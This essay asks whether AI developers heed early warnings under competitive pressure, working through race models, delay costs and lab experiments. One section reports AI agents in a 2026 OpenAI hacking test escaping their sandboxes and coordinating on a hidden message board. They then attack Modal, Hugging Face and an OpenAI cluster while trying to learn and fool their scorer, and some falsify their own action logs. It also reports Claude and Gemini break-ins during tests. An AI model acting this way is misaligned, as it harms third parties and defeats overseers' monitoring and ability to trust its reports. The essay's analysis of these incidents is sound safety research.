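# Will the engineers, investors and governments behind AI heed early warnings when a competitive advantage is at stake?

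## What counts as an early warning about AI, and what does heeding one cost?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies compete to build the most capable models, and some of the people building them think the models could do serious harm. A company that slows down to deal with a danger gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. If it continues, it keeps the benefits of any lead, while everyone shares the danger. That makes it uncertain whether anyone will act on a warning that comes early enough to be useful.

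An early warning is evidence of a serious danger that people receive before the harm occurs, while they can still act on it. It is also still open to dispute, because evidence that nobody doubts tends to come after the damage. Heeding a warning means changing what one does because of it, in time, and giving up something significant to do so. A company that publishes a worried statement and carries on as before has acknowledged the warning but not heeded it. An exclusive advantage is a gain that goes to whoever is first or ahead, at the expense of the others, such as a market that settles on one product or a weapon that only one side has.

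Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as the top four in September 2026. A developer's safety framework is its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. It makes a lead in the race more important, because the developer with the best model also has the best tool for building the next one and so may extend its lead.

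### Four kinds of warning

One kind of early warning is a test result that crosses a threshold the developer set in advance. This ought to be the hardest kind to dismiss, since the company wrote the rule itself, but the company usually also decides whether the rule applies. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "critical" level for hacking ability when it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI promises to halt further development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards, but words like "many" and "hardened" leave plenty of room for interpretation. In July 2026 an OpenAI model did something that looked a lot like what the definition describes. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes asking the company whether the model qualified and getting no answer. A month later OpenAI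 wrote only that its next class of models "may have" critical abilities.

An incident is a real failure that does little damage. It is useful as a warning because it is real and nobody was badly hurt, but the lack of serious harm also makes it easy to dismiss. It nearly always has a mundane cause too, and once engineers have fixed that cause, the matter can look closed.

Warnings can also come from insiders, who know the most, but outsiders cannot see their evidence and can usually find a motive for the warning. In September 2026, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed him. A listener may take that as alarming testimony or as another claim about how powerful the company's products are.

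Expert forecasts are another kind of early warning. Heeding one means making sacrifices now over something that has not happened. Nobody can check a forecast until its date arrives, when it can no longer serve as a warning. Anyone who finds a forecast inconvenient can also point to an older one that failed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models ran as AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must retrieve a hidden piece of data to prove that it got in. OpenAI ran the agents without the safeguards it puts on its public products, but in isolated virtual computers that should have cut them off from the internet and from each other.

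Some of the tasks were impossible. Of the 898, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that got stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They found ways to leave each other messages and get onto the internet, then went after targets unrelated to their task. They broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company. From there they moved on to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts more than a million AI models and datasets, where they ran their own code on dozens of servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and got credentials for the company's internal messaging. Between July 13 and July 19 they turned back to OpenAI's networks and took full control of a research cluster.

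Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it did not know whose system it was. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and on July 21 OpenAI said publicly that the agents were its own.

In late May a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. In early July agent activity caused an outage, and the security team fixed the problems it knew about and let the tests resume within days. The people leading that repair did not know about the message board or what it meant. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. The Stack, a technology news site, relays a *Financial Times* report that earlier tests had shown models escaping their environments, and that someone had warned OpenAI its training approach could end in a breakaway hacking incident.

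OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. Their report of August 26, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), put the number of agents on the message board at roughly 1,200. These agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 active on the board as the attack got going, over 90% joined quickly. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they went along because it might help the group cheat.

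The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the campaign gained them nothing. Some agents also learned to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain such falsifications, and as far as the investigators could see, all of them were small trials. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the work under the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. A few agents refused to take part.

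The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine. Their remit did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or of its response. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues also admit that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected judgment calls in the drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. Even unpaid assessors have a reason to be gentle if they depend on developers to invite them.

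In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, gives two reasons for treating the attack as a warning to the whole industry. He concedes that the incident is "easy to dismiss" because it hurt no one and did little economic damage. First, he argues, the damage was small only because the agents' abilities were limited. He fears that a more skilled swarm with the same disregard for limits could take over much of the world's internet-connected machinery within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Second, milder versions had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic, so he argues that every frontier developer should act as if this one had happened to it. The essay set off a round of calls for pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI progress so that safety work can keep up.

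Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, went further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She also doubts there will be another warning this clear, because later agents may hide their actions better. Neither her deadline nor Amodei's had arrived by early December 2026.

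Many people were unimpressed by the attack. In replies that Platformer collected, some called it a marketing stunt, and others said software has no intentions, so there was nothing to worry about. More serious critics blamed the company. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that OpenAI described its own control failure "in the register of awe", and quotes the security specialist Dan Guido, who called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, likewise argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice would have prevented the failure.

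The critics are largely right about the cause, and OpenAI's own figures support them. In a later test, the settings it uses for its public chatbot cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But weak safeguards don't explain why hundreds of agents went ahead after noting that they shouldn't. Klonick was also writing four weeks before anyone outside knew how many agents had taken part. And negligence is not a reassuring explanation if the worry is that competition makes companies careless. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) points out that in the week after the disclosure, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pushing for a quick release of the company's latest model, which had taken part in the attack.

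Other developers had similar, smaller cases. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and it later found a fourth. In each, a Claude model that had been told it was in a simulation broke into real systems, because a set-up mistake had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic at first described these as closer to operational failures, but concluded in September that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the targets were real. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during an outside firm's test in May, which Google confirmed in September after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports Google's conclusion that there was no damage and no misalignment, meaning no conflict between the model's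 behaviour and its makers' intentions. Google said that Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems were real, which Claude did not always do. CNN reported in August that a model from Meta had also hacked another company during testing.

### Five steps, and what each costs when rivals do nothing

A company can respond to a warning in five ways, ranked here from the cheapest to the most expensive. Only the last three can count as heeding it, and only if they come in time. OpenAI's repair in early July was a safeguard of sorts, but it addressed the outage and not the agents' conduct. By late August the company had reached the fourth response, which was too late for Hugging Face but perhaps not for whatever larger danger the incident pointed to.

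1. Acknowledge. The company says that the danger is real, as OpenAI did when it called the attack a "warning shot". This costs almost nothing. Klonick thinks it can even pay, since a story about models too powerful to contain also advertises the models. There is some risk to trust: one security researcher she cites asked why any business would give OpenAI sensitive data again.

2. Study. The company investigates, or lets others do so. METR's six days used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases and signed an agreement with METR for an eight-week investigation. These are small sums for companies that are preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars. The larger cost is that the findings may embarrass the company that paid for them, while a rival that never looks has nothing to explain.

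3. Add a safeguard. The work goes on under tighter controls. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This takes computing power and staff time that rivals can spend on better models, and it goes on taking them. Safeguards on a product can also drive customers elsewhere. Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to defend itself, because of limits that the US government had required, and turned to Chinese ones.

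4. Delay. The company still means to build or release the model, but later. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models and in late August was still holding back its largest planned run, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Here the company starts to pay with its lead. If it is four months ahead and waits two, it stays ahead; if it waits six while its rivals keep their pace, it falls two months behind. Recursive self-improvement could make the loss bigger, since a model that arrives late also starts late on helping to build its successor. Martin, at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the result as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

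5. Stop. The company gives up the model, or a whole line of work. (The halt that OpenAI's framework promises would count as a stop only if the safeguards never came; otherwise it is a long delay.) The company forfeits the exclusive advantage and much of what it has already spent. If its rivals carry on, they may build the same thing a little later, and then it has paid the full price for a danger that is still there.

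## Why would a developer that sees the danger keep racing?

Two developers can both see a danger, each wish the other would slow down, and both keep racing. A small game with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose two developers are competing for leadership in AI, which is worth 100, and each must either race or pause. If only one races, it gains the lead. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance of leading, worth 50 on average. Racing can also cause a disaster in which each developer loses 100 and neither gains the lead. The chance of disaster is 10% if one developer races, 20% if both do, and zero if both pause.

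If its rival pauses, a developer that races wins 100 nine times out of ten and loses 100 the tenth time, for an average of 80. Pausing too would yield only 50. If its rival races, racing yields 20 on average (80% of 50, minus 20% of 100), while pausing yields -10, because the developer gets no prize and still suffers if its rival causes a disaster. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both developers race and get 20 each, although neither has misjudged the danger and both could have had 50 by pausing.

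Now suppose a warning convinces both developers that the risks are 30% and 40%. Racing alone is then worth 40, less than the 50 from pausing together. But if the rival races anyway, joining in is worth −10 on average and staying out is worth −30. Each developer now does best by doing whatever the other does, which makes this what game theorists call a coordination game. The warning has made a joint pause stable, because neither side would gain by breaking it, whereas both would have gained at the original risks. It still hasn't given either developer a reason to stop alone.

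The warning has to convince both developers, though. One that still believes the 10% and 20% figures will race regardless. Its rival expects this and races too, because it would lose 10 by racing and 30 by holding back. Since one unconvinced developer is enough to keep both racing, the effect of a warning depends a good deal on whether rivals believe each other's warnings.

Changing how the prize is split can do more than changing the risk. Suppose the risks are the original ones, but a lone racer takes 60 and leaves 40 for the developer that paused. If the other developer pauses, pausing yields 50 and racing yields 44. If the other races, pausing yields 26 and racing yields 20. Pausing is the better choice in both cases as long as the lone racer's share of the prize is below two-thirds.

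| Version of the game | Both pause | Race alone | Pause while the other races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: risks 10% and 20%, prize 100 to 0 | 50 | 80 | -10 | 20 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| Higher risks: 30% and 40% | 50 | 40 | -30 | -10 | Do what the rival does |
| Prize split 60 to 40, original risks | 50 | 44 | 26 | 20 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

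Whether the real race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on numbers that nobody knows. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, includes sliders that let readers enter their own odds of disaster. Economists have mostly left the numbers open instead and worked out which conditions lead to which game.

### Close rivals and crowded races

Developers usually choose how careful to be, rather than between full speed and a full stop. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built the earliest of these models around that choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team draws a capability at random and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 after a disaster.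 Its payoff when a rival succeeds depends on "enmity", which ranges from zero, where a rival's success is as good as winning, to full, where it is as bad as a disaster.

In the model, teams take fewer precautions the more they mind losing. They take more when capabilities vary widely, because skill then mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little. Adding teams can also make the race more dangerous. For example, when each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, capabilities range from 0 to 2, and nobody knows how capable any team is, two teams will both choose full safety. Five teams will each choose a safety level of 0.4 out of 1, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

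In this model, disaster becomes more likely as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. With the same two teams, the chance of disaster is zero when neither knows either capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both. When both capabilities are known, the leader bases its level of safety on the size of its lead, so a closer race is more dangerous. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety of 0.3, because with any more the runner-up could win by dropping its own precautions.

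Total ignorance is never more dangerous than the alternatives, but secrecy isn't always safer than openness. When enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the formulas give a 78% chance of disaster if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to total ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Today, developers can test a rival's public model on the day it comes out.

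Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model how the number of competitors affects the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Each firm in the model divides its resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, more of them go to speed, and the first AGI is more likely to be catastrophic.

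A firm expects to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, it expects to lose but races anyway "because other firms are racing," as Dziuda explains in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work. Staying out of the race doesn't protect a firm if another firm is going to cause the catastrophe. Likewise, in the second version of the game, a developer facing a racing rival races too, because it would rather lose 10 than 30.

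This gives a less cynical reading of executives who warn about AI while building it. They may want rules that bind everyone because the rules would free them from a race they don't like. But a company that is ahead might also like rules that hold its rivals back, so this reading doesn't show that any particular executive is sincere.

### Going too early and waiting too long

Competition doesn't always make firms release sooner. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms with similar products that may be unsafe. Each can release its product now or test it for one period first. Testing detects an unsafe product only some of the time, while release always reveals whether the product is safe. A firm whose product proves unsafe after release withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. If only one firm releases now and its product proves safe, that firm keeps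 more than half of the market when its rival enters.

Suppose that the two firms' products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 55% chance that they are unsafe. A safe product earns 1 per period, an unsafe one costs its maker 1, and testing is perfect. Releasing now has an expected loss of 0.10 in the first period, and a test would reveal just as much as a release. If the firms acted together, they would wait, and each would earn an expected 0.225.

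When the firms decide separately, their choices depend on how much of the market the first mover keeps. If it keeps 80%, each firm does better by releasing immediately, whatever the other does, and both end up with 0.175. At 70%, each releases early only if it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues attribute to a fear of missing out. At 60%, both wait. A fairly modest change in the reward for being first therefore takes the firms through the same three games as in the table above.

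Firms can also make the opposite mistake of holding back too long when testing is poor and their products are alike. A rival's release is then the best test available, and it's free. Each firm would like the other to go first, so sometimes neither does, even though they would earn more in total by releasing and learning whether the technology is safe. For a given first-mover advantage, as the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, firms go from releasing too early to holding back too long. At still higher probabilities, no firm would release early, with or without competition.

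This usefully corrects the idea that rivalry can only make developers hurry, but it fits ordinary product failures better than the dangers people warned about in 2026. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can stop the harm by withdrawing an unsafe product. They also assume that testing is harmless, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before there was any product to withdraw.

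### When both could slow down

In all of these models, developers choose once or at most twice, but real developers can change speed every month and watch what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed between zero and a maximum. Safety research advances at a constant rate below that maximum. There is no risk unless the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. While it is ahead, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. Pacing in this model means advancing exactly as fast as safety research.

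If the risk is low, both firms race, and there isn't really a dilemma between them. Each earns more when both race than when both pace themselves, because the extra growth outweighs the chance of losing everything. This calculation leaves out the harm a disaster would do to anyone else.

At intermediate risk, both firms would rather pace than race, and they can keep pacing because each knows that if it starts racing, the other will too. But they can also get stuck racing, because a leader that slows down when its rival never will gives up its lead for only a brief period of safety. In one worked case, the leader earns 0.3396 if it slows down first and 0.3448 if it races from the start. That loss is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to deter a firm that cares only about profit.

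When the risk is high, developers can sustain a safe pace, and racing at every moment no longer makes sense. Even against a rival that always races, a leader whose capabilities have not moved ahead of safety work gains by keeping to the safe pace for a while before speeding up again.

The boundaries between these cases depend on how fast safety research moves. Suppose each unit of capability raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1, and the risk is the same however far the leader gets ahead of safety research. If safety advances at half of the firms' top speed, pacing becomes possible once the hazard (the rate at which disaster arrives) reaches 0.5, and constant racing is no longer possible above 1.0. If safety advances at nine-tenths of top speed, those thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms give up less growth by keeping to a faster safe pace.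 Patience can also help and never hurts, since a patient firm gives more weight to the dangers that build up late in a race.

In the original one-off game, both developers prefer a joint pause but neither can rely on it. In this model, each can see and respond to what the other does, so two firms whose capabilities start level with safety can keep pacing whenever both prefer it to racing. But if they wait too long to heed a warning and capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader would lose too much by pausing long enough for safety to catch up, so it races on.

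Secrecy weakens the arrangement. If a firm kept a new model internal for some months before outsiders learned of it, it could race unseen and have a lasting lead by the time its rival responded. At intermediate risk, pacing survives only if that delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that one way to shorten it is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access.

Armstrong and colleagues seemed to find the opposite, that openness is dangerous. The results differ because of what the firms learn and when. In the 2013 model, each team moves once, so it can use news of a rival's strength only to decide how many corners to cut. In the 2026 model, a firm learns what its rival is doing while it can still respond, and the rival holds back because it expects that response. The 2026 model better fits developers that can watch and respond to each other. The 2013 model may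 still describe the end of a race, when nobody expects another turn.

Some evidence suggests that company leaders see themselves in the coordination game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei, of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, and neither man gave anything up by saying he would support a pause. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, use the exchange as the starting point for a model in which stopping is permanent and each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop.

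If that suspicion is strong enough, both firms race until disaster, which is certain to come eventually in this model. With more trust, they could either stop at once or race to the end. Faster detection doesn't always help, because a firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. At middling levels of trust, the temptation to wait can undo an early stop that would otherwise have held.

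*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026, first posted in December 2025) is much bleaker. Tan argues that even a disaster short of extinction would not slow the race, because a greater danger gives nobody a reason to wait. If ruin would hit both players equally, and is equally likely whatever the second one does, it doesn't affect the second one's choice. In the game above, if the risk is 90% whether one developer races or both do, joining yields -85 and staying out yields -90, so joining is still better. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region".

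This result depends on the risk being the same whether one developer races or two. If a second racer adds enough danger, for example by raising the risk from 30% to 60%, pausing is best whatever the rival does. The separate break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google suggest that each additional developer adds some risk. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model applies to the choice before a race starts, whereas today's race is already under way.

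### How much of the hurry comes from the contest?

A developer might hurry because it wants its profits sooner, because others will bear much of the danger, or because it wants to beat its rivals. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure each of these reasons. The November paper follows three developers from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable.

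Gan asks how much a month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard before a developer accepted it. If one rule bound all three developers, a reduction of 0.25% a month would be just enough to make up for the delay in profits. A developer acting alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so it would need a reduction three times as large, 0.75%. Delay also improves its rivals' chances of winning the prize, which adds another 7.5 percentage points. The total is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the reduction needed under a common rule.

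In the main scenario, racing developers get through the whole period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that suits them best, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. The chance under racing would fall to 12% if the prize no longer depended on speed, and to 33% if the contest stayed but each developer counted all of the hazard from its own research. So neither the contest nor the uncounted hazard explains a race this fast on its own. The contest accounts for 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it first, and for 39% if he removes it after making developers count the full hazard.

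Gan presents these as results for a scenario. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research and then set the strength of the contest to produce that figure, so the 7.5 is whatever was left to explain. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's share of the gap averages 44% over the two orders of removal, down from 65%. The model also leaves out what developers would earn from customers along the way, which helps explain why a rule allowing almost no capability research for years looks so attractive.

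If one of the three companies heeds a warning alone and slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research from 50% of computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. To achieve this, the company that slows gives up most of its chance at the prize.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a firm slowing down first. In their model, a firm that can convincingly commit itself to caution leads its rivals to slow down as well. In Gan's model, when one developer slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business, but speed up if it is small. Such a commitment is hard to make believable, and in Gan's model a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't hold because each company would gain by breaking it.

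### Winner takes all, ruin for all, one mind per company

The bleakest results depend on the leader taking nearly everything. Choi and colleagues list three reasons to expect a large reward for being first: the data that a popular product collects from its users, the cost to customers of switching, and recursive self-improvement. They also cite economists who think the data advantage may be weak in some markets.

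The argument for racing between countries is about power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a dispute over whether AI far beyond human ability would give one state a decisive advantage. Some analysts fear that such AI could neutralise an enemy's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would prevent this, and others expect spies to wipe out any lead before long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) that supporters of racing overestimate how much the winner would benefit.

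A race can start without a decisive prize if enough people believe in one. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's version of that belief, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but see less sign of it in China, which in their judgement does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Developers may also race for much less than total victory. In Gan's main scenario, three companies race even though the contest is far from winner-takes-all. A company a full year ahead of two level rivals has only a 55% chance of the prize.

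The assumption that a disaster ruins every player is also doubtful, and dropping it can make things better or worse. If the harm falls mostly on the public, developers have little reason to count it when deciding whether to race. In the second version of the game, with risks of 30% and 40%, suppose a disaster costs the developers only the prize. Racing alone then yields 70, compared with 50 for pausing together, and joining a racing rival yields 30, compared with zero for pausing while the rival races. Racing is again the best choice whatever the other developer does, even though the same risks made a joint pause possible when a disaster ruined everyone.

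A developer can benefit from caution if the harm from a failure falls mostly on the company that caused it. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a firm that waits may have the market to itself after its rival's product fails. The warnings of 2026 include embarrassing break-ins, which hurt the company responsible more than its competitors, and the loss of control that Amodei and Cotra worry about, which would hurt everyone. A developer could be quite careful to prevent break-ins and still race towards a loss of control.

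Finally, these models treat each company as a single decision-maker with one set of payoffs. OpenAI did not act as one before the Hugging Face attack, when what one team had seen never reached the people making repairs. People inside a company also want different things. An engineer who expects to be alive in forty years has more to lose from a catastrophe than a fund that plans to sell its shares in two years. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of the harm to society, and in their model impatience makes racing harder to escape. The game a company is playing may therefore depend on who makes its decisions.

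## Do people behave as the race models predict?

The formal models assume that developers work out what each choice is worth and take the best one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested real people in a similar race. The study recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished. Each played one of two companies competing for "technological supremacy".

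In every round, both players simultaneously choose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moves a player's company forward 1 step, and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earns more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chooses Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chooses Unsafe. A race lasts at least five rounds. It has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so the expected length is nine rounds. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

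At the end, the winner risks a "setback" that wipes out all their earnings. The risk is proportional to the share of rounds in which they played Unsafe, reaching its maximum if they did so in every round. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and players could see their own risk build up on the screen. Players who tie for first place can also suffer a setback, but the loser cannot.

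Two players who always play Safe can expect 59 points each. Two who always play Unsafe can expect 61 when the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. If players had to pick one move for the whole race, this would be a coordination game at 60% and 90%.

### Why a laggard gambles

In a hypothetical race with a maximum risk of 60%, both players know that the fifth round is the last, which the real players never knew. Both play Safe for three rounds, and in the fourth only one switches to Unsafe. That player now leads by 4.5 steps to 4, and by 5.4 points to 3.6. The table shows what each player can expect to finish with.

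| Last round | Laggard plays Safe | Laggard plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Safe | Leader 93.6, laggard 4.6 | Leader 49.3, laggard 49.3 |
| Leader plays Unsafe | Leader 81.9, laggard 4.2 | Leader 81.6, laggard 5.6 |

A laggard who plays Safe is certain to lose. If the laggard plays Unsafe and the leader plays Safe, the laggard draws level and has 3.6 + 2.4 + 50 = 56 points. One Unsafe move in five rounds carries a fifth of the maximum risk, or 12%, so those 56 points are worth 49.3 on average. If the leader also plays Unsafe, the laggard still loses, but losers face no setback and the laggard earns slightly more from the round than by playing Safe.

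The maximum risk barely affects the laggard's choice. Drawing level is worth 54.9 points when the maximum risk is 10% and 45.9 when it is 90%, compared with 4.6 for playing Safe. The leader would play Safe if the laggard did, but can see that the laggard will play Unsafe, and so plays Unsafe too.

### What the players did

Players often chose Unsafe, and the level of danger made little difference. From the second round on, they chose it 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had registered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference.

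The researchers added the 10% group later, and its result is harder to interpret because South Africans made up 69% of that group but only 23% of the group at 60%. In an analysis that adjusted for such differences, and for partners influencing each other, the gap between 10% and the higher levels was not statistically significant. Players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand by having them choose between gambles, did not predict their moves either.

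The rival's last move mattered most. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either move, the chance of playing Unsafe rises from 50% to about 70% if the rival has just played Unsafe. The effect is smaller in a second analysis, which accounts for some pairs playing Unsafe more often than others overall. In that analysis, the chance rises only to 57% for a player who has just played Safe, and the result falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore just reflect that some pairs were more reckless than others.

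The effect of falling behind, which the paper's title emphasizes, has the weakest support of the main findings. After a round in which both players had played Safe, being a full step behind raised a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 57%. That result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out what each player did in the first round (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to play Unsafe again. The findings about falling behind and about rivals both came from analyses that the researchers turned to after their registered predictions had failed.

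This effect is surprisingly weak, given how strongly the payoffs favor gambling when a player is behind. Unsafe moves also help people get ahead, which may hide part of the effect. Fernández Domingos and Han cite older experiments on contests in which people often took more risks when they were unlikely to win, so this race isn't the only evidence for the idea.

### Four strategies

To make sense of the results, the researchers built a model with four simple strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe never change. The other two copy the rival's previous move, as in tit for tat, and differ only in their first move. Conditionally Safe opens with Safe, and Conditionally Antisocial Safe opens with Unsafe. Rather than sort the real players into these types, the researchers simulated a population whose members tend to switch to whichever strategy earns more, and occasionally switch at random. In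 the simulation, Always Unsafe takes over when the maximum risk is 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe when it is 60%, and Conditionally Safe when it is 90%.

The model adds a reason why unconditional caution doesn't last. Against an opponent playing Always Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe in the first round and then copies the opponent finishes half a step ahead. In a nine-round race, that one unsafe move carries a 10% chance of a setback, even when the maximum chance is 90%.

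The model is much less accurate at predicting what people do. If players reliably copied success, nearly everyone would play Unsafe at 60% and hardly anyone would at 90%, but people chose it 56% of the time at both. The model fits better when its players switch at random more often and respond only weakly to payoffs.

The safe outcome at 90% also depends on an odd rule under which losers never face the setback. A player using Conditionally Safe against an Unsafe rival stays half a step behind for the whole race, and so avoids the setback by coming second. Coming second would give no such protection in an AI disaster that hit everyone.

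The stakes were also small. The prize was worth £2, and the players were online volunteers with an average age of 28, not executives with investors to answer to. With a whole company at stake, executives might be more careful, or more desperate to win. And because every player had a rival, the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition and how much from Unsafe earning more each round.

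### When the disaster hits everyone

Experiments inspired by climate change involve a shared danger but no race. Each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common pot, and if the total falls short of a threshold, everyone suffers a heavy loss. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied how precisely groups of ten knew the threshold. When groups knew it was exactly 150 chips, 80% of them avoided the loss. That fell to 40% when they knew only that it was between 145 and 155, and to zero when the range was 140 to 160.

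*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested what happens when a warning arrives partway through a game. The 240 participants each received $40 and played in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, players could pay in $0, $2 or $4, and if their group's total fell short of a threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money. Most groups knew only that the threshold was somewhere between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of these groups got an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

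A warning that put the threshold between $108 and $132 significantly raised contributions, but one that put it between $84 and $156 did not. Groups given the narrower range contributed $124 on average, compared with $101 for groups given no warning. Seven of the ten groups given the narrower range reached $120, the middle of the range, compared with three of the ten given no warning. With so few groups, that difference in success could be due to chance.

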